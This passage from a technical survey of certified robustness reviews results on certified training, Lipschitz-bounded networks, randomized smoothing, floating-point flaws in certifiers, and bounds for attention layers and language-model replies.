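The contrast was smaller on TinyImageNet, where the verifier proved robustness on 17.4 percent of the first 500 images for the teacher and 32.6 percent for the student. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists certified accuracy as about zero for a similar teacher only because the verifier proved robustness on none of the first ten images. If the true rate were 17.4 percent, the verifier would still fail on all ten about 15 percent of the time.

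One reason for the difference is the number of unstable neurons. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) estimated this number by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting the ReLUs that switched between on and off. For digit classifiers with pixel changes up to 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as an advanced form of adversarial training. Certified training also tends to turn many neurons off. Two newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, turned off more neurons than pure interval training in this setting, yet had higher ordinary and certified accuracy. The parameter count can therefore greatly overstate how much of a network a verifier has to analyze for a particular image.

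A small network may not need certified training against very small input changes. Mao and colleagues found that, on a three-layer classifier, interval training gave lower certified accuracy than adversarial training for changes up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), but higher at 0.01 and above.

### Pruning and stable neurons

Pruning, which removes weights or neurons, can make a network easier to verify, but how much it helps depends on what it removes. Boyer et al. (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, removed always-on neurons from verification problems based on semidefinite programming, a slow but precise way to compute bounds. This cut the running time of one formulation by more than half, whatever the proportion of stable neurons. Another ran more than 40 percent faster when always-on neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one. The bounds became somewhat weaker,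 but less so when a larger share of the neurons was stable.

A proof about a pruned network doesn't automatically apply to the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition under which it does. Suppose pruning changes each output score by at most *r* for every allowed input. The difference between two scores can then change by at most 2*r*, so if the correct answer always leads by more than 2*r* in the pruned network, it must also lead in the original. But someone still has to prove the limit *r* for all allowed inputs, and heavier pruning will probably make it larger.

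Pruning can also make the network itself more robust, because removing weights can reduce how strongly its output responds to its input. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that a certified robustness bound for reinforcement-learning controllers never gets worse as pruning increases. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, robustness improved until pruning had removed about 40 percent of the weights, after which the robot's ordinary performance declined. Removing every weight would give the best bound, but the controller would be useless because its output would no longer depend on its input.

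### The best certified accuracy and its cost

The table gives the leading results for ReLU networks from three 2026 papers. The column for ordinary training comes from *CTBENCH* and is for networks with the same seven-layer design. ImageNet64 contains photographs from a large collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images and allowed change | Source | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with ordinary training | Cost in points |
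|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Kaulen and colleagues | 94.00% | 98.52% | 99.50% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 65.08% | 79.21% | 91.27% | 12.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 35.84% | 53.69% | 91.27% | 37.58 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 30.67% | 39.75% | 47.96% | 8.21 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | De Palma | 14.12% | 28.62% | not reported | not known |

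Two networks outside the table did better on CIFAR-10. The standard-width classifier in the 2026 competition benchmark reached 66.0 percent at 2/255. SortNet, an architecture that limits how much its output can change, reached 40.39 percent at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84 percent.

Certified accuracy is much lower on the harder image datasets, but network size doesn't explain this, since all the networks in the table share the same basic design. With ordinary training, a network of this design classifies less than half of the TinyImageNet images correctly, so a certified one is unlikely to score much higher.

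Networks lose ordinary accuracy partly from being made robust and partly from having that robustness made provable. At a distance of 2/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.27 to 88.67 percent, and certified training lowers it by another 9.46 points. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers it by 17.72 points and certified training by another 19.86. At 2/255, the certified network makes about 1.8 times as many errors on unaltered images as the adversarially trained one (20.8 percent against 11.3 percent).

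Published figures are also somewhat too high because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they held back a fifth of the training images and chose settings on those, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse, although having fewer images to train on may account for some of the difference.

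Progress has been slow for larger input perturbations. With careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues got 35.35 percent certified accuracy at 8/255 from pure interval training, a method from 2018. The best 2026 result for a ReLU network in the table is only half a percentage point higher.

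## Image classifiers built to carry guarantees

The networks with certified training still needed a separate verifier, which could spend minutes on one image. Two other approaches build the guarantee into the classifier. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change, so a single run both classifies an image and certifies the answer. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. This takes a lot of computation, but the number of copies doesn't depend on the network's size. With either method, the computation needed for a guarantee grows no faster than the computation needed to run the network, and researchers have applied both to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

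Both methods usually measure changes to an image by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. The experiments described so far instead let every color value change by up to a fixed amount. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps out of 255, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each or a thousand by 8 each, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The main test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

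### From a margin to a radius

The sensor network shows how a Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. Its output is the larger of two readings, so moving the readings by some distance changes the output by at most that distance, which makes its Lipschitz constant 1. Calculating a guarantee then requires only the output and this constant. For the readings (0.5, 0.2), the output is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the alarm threshold, so no change shorter than 0.5 can set off the alarm.

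A classifier with many classes gives each class a score and picks the highest. If *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, then no change shorter than this radius can alter the answer:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × *L*)

The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. Suppose *L* is 1 and the winner leads by 1.4. The smallest change that closes the gap moves each score by 0.7, for a total of √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99. Because *L* is 1, the image must move at least that far.

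A classifier's large lead for one answer is weak evidence that the answer is stable unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network gave the correct answer a lead of 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the original image. A Lipschitz-bounded network's answer was certified to stay the same to a distance of about 0.24. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

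### Multiplying the constants of the layers

Wang and Manchester (2023) note in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper bound. The constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change in its input, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

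The product can be much larger than the true constant. In the sensor network, the first layer can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.85 and the second by up to 1.73, so the product is 3.2, while the true constant is 1. Using the product as the bound reduces the certified radius for the readings (0.5, 0.2) from 0.5 to 0.16.

One cause is that successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the two layers leave the numbers unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs still have a true constant of 1, but the product is about a million. The error can therefore grow exponentially with depth, like the error of interval bounds.

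Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. Every layer therefore has a constant of exactly 1 in every direction, and the product of these constants is exact at any depth. The product is also exact for the Hadamard networks from the last section, whose matrices are orthogonal apart from a scaling factor, even though interval bounds for those networks are very loose.

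ReLUs between the layers also make the product an overestimate, because a ReLU discards any change to a neuron that is off. Many Lipschitz-bounded networks instead take absolute values or sort the neurons' values within small groups, neither of which shrinks a small change.

### How LipNeXt works

Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary training step doesn't preserve orthogonality. Some methods add a penalty for deviating from orthogonality, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others calculate each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. This is exact in principle, but the training program has to evaluate the formula repeatedly for every layer.

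In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson use a third method. Their program removes the part of each training step that would break orthogonality, then applies the rest as a small rotation of the matrix. Computing the rotation exactly requires the matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Because large networks learn in small steps, the first few terms of its series are usually accurate enough, and this adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The small errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

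Image classifiers also have to combine information from neighboring pixels, usually with convolutional filters. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the image's edges wrap around, a filter on a single channel (one number per position) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore uses fixed shifts instead of learned filters. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position (some up, some down, some left and some right), reverses the rotation, and applies another orthogonal matrix. It then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

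Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0 percent, perhaps because the network then lost information about where things were in the picture.

This approach doesn't extend easily to transformers. Standard attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every possible input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

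### Larger networks on ImageNet

To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks on 400 of the ImageNet categories. All the networks in the table have 32 layers, and each has about twice as many parameters as the one above it.

| Width | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
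| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of leveling off. At every size, the network certified 56 to 59 percent of the images it classified correctly, so most of the gain came from classifying more images correctly.

Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4 to 26.9 percent, but 128 layers gave 26.8 percent. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best. A wider network with 8 layers reached 28.6 percent, and a narrower one with 128 layers reached 28.9 percent.

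The next table covers all 1,000 categories. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded designs. The smaller radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 37.6% | not reported |
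| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.2% | 22.4% |

Going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at the larger radius and 0.9 at the smaller one. Extra training images helped more. The 86-million-parameter BRONet, trained with added images from an image generator, did slightly better than the billion-parameter LipNeXt, which was trained without them.

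On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through the training data took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt took less time because its simpler operations can use fast, low-precision arithmetic.

Even the largest network, when trained for a radius of 1, classified only 41.0 percent of unaltered images correctly. In theory, the Lipschitz limit can still allow high accuracy. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if images of different classes always lie at least twice the certified distance apart, some Lipschitz-bounded function classifies all of them correctly and robustly. This doesn't establish whether training can find such a function from a limited number of examples.

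### Cases where more parameters did not help

On CIFAR-10, a larger LipNeXt did worse at the larger radii unless it was trained on more data. The radii in the table are in units of 1/255.

| Parameters | Extra generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
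| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely and its robustness doesn't carry over to new ones. CIFAR-10 is a small collection, and when generated images were added, the larger network did better at every radius. More data has diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which certified accuracy rose by about five points each time the CIFAR-10 training set doubled.

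Design can matter more than size. On TinyImageNet, a 2023 network called SLL could still be certified with 1.1 billion parameters, but two much smaller networks did better. SLL reached 12.0 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Wang and Manchester's network, with 39 million parameters, reached 13.4 percent, and it also beat SLL at both smaller radii and on unaltered images. Their design lets individual layers amplify a change, but restricts neighboring layers together so that the whole network still has a Lipschitz constant of 1. This excludes fewer useful networks than restricting every layer separately. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 15.2 percent.

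### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with an ordinary image classifier. It adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, to every color value of an image and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it may still be easy to fool.

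Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies of a picture. How far could someone alter the picture before "cat" loses its majority? Cohen and colleagues answer this by finding the least favorable network that is consistent with *p*. When there are two classes, its boundary between "cat" and "not cat" is flat and lies at right angles to the alteration. For a share *p* of the noisy copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from the picture. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share *p* of a normal distribution below it. An alteration of length *d* moves the picture that much closer to the boundary, and the share of votes for "cat" becomes

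Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*)

This is more than half as long as *d* is less than

radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and 99 percent of the votes are for "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 1.16. After a change of length 1, at least 63 percent of the votes would still be for "cat". The formula also works with several classes if *p* is more than half, because all the other answers can count as "not cat".

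The formula doesn't contain the network's size, depth or architecture. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing itself imposes a Lipschitz limit. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share gives a value that changes by at most 1/*σ* per unit of distance, whatever the network.

Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so *p* has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose 100,000 copies are all classified as "cat". *p* could still be slightly below 1. If it were 0.99993, the probability of a unanimous vote would be about 0.1 percent, since 0.99993 to the power 100,000 is about 0.001. With 99.9 percent confidence, *p* is therefore at least 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so the certified radius is 3.81*σ*, which is the largest radius a sample of this size can certify at that confidence level.

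Using more copies raises this ceiling slowly, from about 3.2*σ* with 10,000 copies to about 4.35*σ* with a million. Certifying much larger distances therefore requires more noise, which also hides details in the picture.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* for one smoothed ImageNet classifier, using 10,000 copies per image. With *σ* = 0.5, it classified 74.4 percent of the unaltered images correctly and certified 52.4 percent at radius 1. It certified none at radius 2 because the ceiling was 1.6. With *σ* = 1, it certified 24.0 percent at radius 2, but the share of unaltered images it classified correctly fell to 56.0 percent and the share it certified at radius 1 fell to 37.4 percent.

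### Larger denoisers and classifiers

The certified radius grows as the network classifies noisy images more accurately. With *σ* = 0.5, a network that is right on 90 percent of an image's noisy copies gives a radius of 0.64, and one that is right on 99.9 percent gives 1.55. Smoothing can therefore benefit directly from larger and better image models, including transformers.

But ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on such images and certified 37 percent of ImageNet images at radius 1. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to use an existing classifier without retraining it, by putting a second network in front of it to remove the noise.

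In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that existing diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise, make good denoisers. They put a 552-million-parameter diffusion model in front of a 305-million-parameter classifier and trained neither further. The combination certified 71.1 percent of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier methods and 33 percent for the original denoised smoothing. At radius 1, it certified 54.3 percent.

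A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of steps. Carlini and colleagues used only one, which was much faster and made the classifier more accurate on the resulting pictures. They suggest that the extra steps can only destroy information about the original picture, because each one adds new noise.

Better training can matter more than a larger classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used the same denoiser with a classifier of only 87 million parameters. The denoiser's errors produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the team searched for noise that led to especially harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The classifier certified 74 percent of images at radius 0.5 and 64 percent at radius 1. These are the highest figures compared here,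 but they come from only 100 test images, so the 64 percent has a margin of error of about nine points.

Sun and colleagues instead let the amount of noise vary. A first smoothed network picks a noise level for each image, and a second stage classifies the image at that level. The chosen noise level stays the same within one distance of the image and the answer stays the same within another, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 48.0 percent at radius 1 and 17.0 percent at radius 2. The fixed level of *σ* = 0.5 did better at radius 1 but certified nothing at radius 2.

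This sampling is slow. Carlini and colleagues report processing 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 GPU, so 100,000 copies of one picture take about two minutes. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per image, so the 10,000 copies they used would take about four hours on one GPU. Researchers therefore usually test smoothing on 1,000 ImageNet images or fewer. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies.

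### Small changes to every pixel

A Euclidean guarantee becomes weaker for changes spread over the whole image as the number of input values grows. If each of *d* values changes by *ε*, the total distance is *ε*√*d*. A certified radius *r* therefore covers changes to every value only up to

*ε* = *r* / √*d*

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to 4.6 steps out of 255 in every value at once. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only two thirds of a step. Covering 8 steps would take a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the full range of a color value.

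No analysis of the same votes can certify a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every alteration larger than the certified radius, some network would produce the same vote shares on the original picture but give a different answer after the alteration. A stronger guarantee requires more information about the network or a different kind of noise.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher resolution has a compensating advantage, because larger pictures stay recognizable with more noise. Suppose a picture grows from 56 to 224 pixels on each side. Each old pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging a block reduces the noise by a factor of four. The classifier can then tolerate four times as much noise, which gives four times the radius. Since √*d* also grows by a factor of four, the guarantee for each color value stays the same. This works because neighboring pixels contain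 much of the same information, so adding unrelated measurements would not have the same benefit.

After this conversion, smoothing compares well with interval-based training. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56 percent of images at radius 1.5, enough to cover a change of almost one step to every value. The best interval-trained network in the last section certified 14 percent at one step, on the same kind of photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. But the smoothed classifier had the advantage of much larger networks, and its guarantee is only statistical.

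On CIFAR-10, the order is reversed. LipNeXt's guaranteed accuracy is 55.8 percent at a radius of 108/255, which allows every value to change by just under two steps. The best interval-trained networks reached 65 to 66 percent for changes of that size. But LipNeXt correctly classified 92.7 percent of unaltered pictures, compared with 79 percent for the best interval-trained network in the last section's table. Its guarantee also covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

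### Deterministic and statistical guarantees

The table compares results on ImageNet at radius 1. For scale, the larger classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6 percent accurate without added noise or any guarantee.

| Classifier | Guarantee | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Statistical | 857 million | 77.1% | 54.3% |
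| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical | 639 million | 79% | 64% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical | about 880 million | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | Deterministic | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy by about 10 to 15 points, while LipNeXt loses more than half of it. Making Lipschitz-bounded networks larger is unlikely to close this gap by itself. If each doubling in size continued to add 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need about 25 more doublings to match the 2022 result.

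In return, LipNeXt gives a deterministic guarantee after one run. Smoothing usually allows a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate is wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this too high for security-critical uses and say that a lower rate would require many more copies. But when the vote is unanimous, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling for 100,000 copies only from 3.81*σ* to 3.64*σ*, and doubling the number of copies is enough to restore it. The larger practical problem is that smoothing already needs thousands of runs for each certificate.

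Rounding errors and software flaws can make deterministic guarantees wrong too. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that exploited flaws in one certification tool's code. The tool certified a model on 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found many counterexamples within that distance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports the discovery of these flaws and presents a replacement whose code is proved correct. The proof still assumes that the network itself runs without rounding.

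In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this assumption matters. For three normally trained networks, rounding produced false certificates, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary digital images found none at the standard distances. Murray then changed an MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors on a real computer. The verified tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at its standard distance, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false.

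Rounding is therefore dangerous mainly when an untrusted party supplies the network. Murray's own certifier adds a proven limit on rounding errors and rejects every certificate the search had refuted. It works on fully connected networks much smaller than LipNeXt, which is trained with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues warn that this low precision makes LipNeXt's guarantee depend on the arithmetic used throughout training and in the final check.

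### Whether such small changes are worth certifying

A common objection is that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes. They can put a sticker on a road sign or wear patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system. A sticker 32 pixels square covers only 2 percent of an ImageNet picture, but if it shifts every color value underneath by half its range, the distance is about 28, far larger than any radius in this section. The threat from tiny changes also looks exaggerated, because an attacker needs full control of the digital image to adjust every pixel precisely.

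Mangal and colleagues acknowledge both criticisms and defend certification as a minimum requirement. They argue that a network that changes its answer because of an invisible change to the image must be relying on something irrelevant to the task, whether or not anyone attacks it. They also argue that larger models and more data have not removed this weakness. Work on small changes can also be a starting point for other guarantees. For example, a rotated picture may be far from the original in pixel values, but a verifier can treat the angle as the input and certify a small range of angles.

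Mangal and colleagues also doubt that anyone could formally define the broader property people want, which is that pictures with the same meaning should get the same answer. A second neural network could judge whether two pictures have the same meaning, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The numerical distance between two pictures is a crude measure of whether they share a meaning, but researchers can use it in a proof.

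Testing a defense against known attacks cannot show that it will resist new ones, and stronger attacks have often defeated defenses that passed such tests. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower limit on accuracy against every attacker who stays within the stated distance, including those using methods not yet invented. The proof assumes that images of different classes are at least twice that distance apart and that alterations within the distance never change the correct answer.

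These arguments justify certification as a test that a reliable classifier should pass, but passing doesn't protect against stickers or other large changes. Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact is unclear, since companies deploy models that attackers can fool and few use certified defenses. They see the most promise in networks trained for certification from the start, with a check fast enough to run on every input. A system could then reject any picture it can't certify or send that picture to a person.

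## What has been proved about transformers and language models

Researchers have proved statements about language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but these proofs use only the probabilities that a model assigns to possible replies, not its weights. Each proof covers a single prompt or a random sample of prompts. Following a transformer's internal calculations over a whole set of inputs is harder, mainly because of attention, which combines information from different parts of the input.

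### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which in an image are small patches. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all calculated from the input. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

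The layer's output for a token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and multiplying their ranges can give loose bounds. Suppose a query and a key both equal *x*, which ranges from −1 to 1. Their product is *x*², which is never negative, but multiplying the two ranges gives −1 to 1. The same problem arises when the attention weights multiply the values. Splitting into cases also helps less than it does with a ReLU, which is a straight line in each of its two cases, because products and exponentials stay curved however finely a verifier divides their ranges.

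The softmax adds another difficulty, because each weight depends on all the scores. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 4, and each exp(*s*) can be anywhere from 1 to 2. Each weight is then between 0.2 and 0.5. A verifier that treats the weights separately calculates a minimum output of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. This output is impossible, because the first token would need a weight of 0.6 for the weights to add up to 1, and its maximum is 0.5.

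*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, May 2026) gives a method that finds the true minimum. It shows that raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the output in only one direction, so the minimum always has every score at one end of its range. The tokens with the lowest values get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so the verifier only has to find how many tokens get their highest scores. In the example, giving high scores to the 0, 1, 2 or 3 lowest-valued tokens produces outputs of 1.67, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.67, so the minimum is 1.2. With 128 tokens there are 129 options to check, compared with about 10³⁸ combinations of high and low scores.

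Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. The table gives the share of correctly classified MNIST digits for which each method proved robustness.

| Digits | Tokens | Allowed change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 only | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 and 1 only | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
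| All ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

They also tested a more complete transformer block on small pictures of clothing. Judging by its dimensions, it had only about 8,000 weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. The network classified 70.8 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the new step raised its certified accuracy from 5.6 to 14.0 percent for pixel changes of up to 0.02. A network half as wide was slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures but had a certified accuracy of 25.2 percent. The smaller network was easier to verify here, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

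The effect of the number of tokens is less clear. In tests on artificial attention problems, the share proved fell from 18 percent with four tokens to zero with 32 or more. Yet the digit classifier with 49 tokens did better than the one with 16.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method that uses only the range of each score can give a better bound. A better bound therefore requires information about how the scores depend on one another and on the values. Their networks had a single block, whereas a language model has dozens, and the loose bounds from each block would carry over to the next. Even on the competition's vision transformers, which had two or three layers, the best verifier failed to settle more than a third of the instances.

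### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Most verifiers take only a network's weights and a specification as input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also used an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each had one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, and its dimensions imply 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

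The statement to prove is a lower bound on this accuracy. Unlike local robustness, the bound covers every possible input, but accuracy is an average, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations.

The team studied the weights and found that each network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input (5, 20, 21, 9), the network gives about 77 percent of its attention to 21 and almost all the rest to 20, so it returns 21.

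The network's structure lets a proof check far fewer inputs. To show that the network is right on (5, 20, 21, 9), it is enough to check sequences that contain 21, end in 9 and include at most one of 5 and 20. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

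| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, without regrouping terms | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because they bound parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for every part at once. Regrouping the terms that vary together tightens the bounds, and it doubled the accuracy that the shortest proofs could establish.

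Errors can also compound when a proof involves simplifying several matrices that are multiplied together. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it. The second-largest pattern is about 620 times weaker, so replacing the finished product with its main pattern introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the individual matrices first, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

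The same weakness makes interval bounds so loose in deep networks, and a large language model has many more matrices to combine. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, a proof would have to multiply out the matrices or accept a very weak bound.

For now, the method may be more useful for testing explanations. Among proofs of the same length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely had higher proved accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call compact proofs a promising approach because they take account of many qualities of a good explanation. (Jaburi also helped to write one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.) Their argument supports using proofs to judge explanations, but it doesn't settle whether proofs can be short and tight for larger networks.

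### Bounding the replies to one prompt

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce many different replies, so verification involves finding how likely a bad one is. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a reply obeys a rule. The rule can be any program that reads a finished reply and always gives the same verdict on it.

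Suppose a user asks an office assistant for the door code, and the rule forbids digits in the reply. The table shows a search through the possible replies, with one run of the model per row. Each number in the third column is the probability of the whole text up to that point.

| Run | Text to continue | Possible continuations | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start of reply) | "Sorry" 0.70, "It's" 0.20, "Ask" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
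| 2 | "Sorry" | end of reply 0.63, "but" 0.07 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 | "It's" | "4921" 0.12, "secret" 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 4 | "Ask" | "reception" 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 5 | "Ask reception" | end of reply 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The lower limit is the total probability of the finished replies that obey the rule, and the upper limit is one minus the total probability of the texts found to break it. No later token can remove the digits in "It's 4921", so the verifier can reject every reply that begins this way at once. After five runs, 73 percent of the probability belongs to acceptable replies, 12 percent to violations and 15 percent to texts that the search hasn't finished. The assistant obeys the rule with a probability between 0.73 and 0.88. Someone who sampled ten replies instead would have a 4 to 28 percent chance of seeing no leak.

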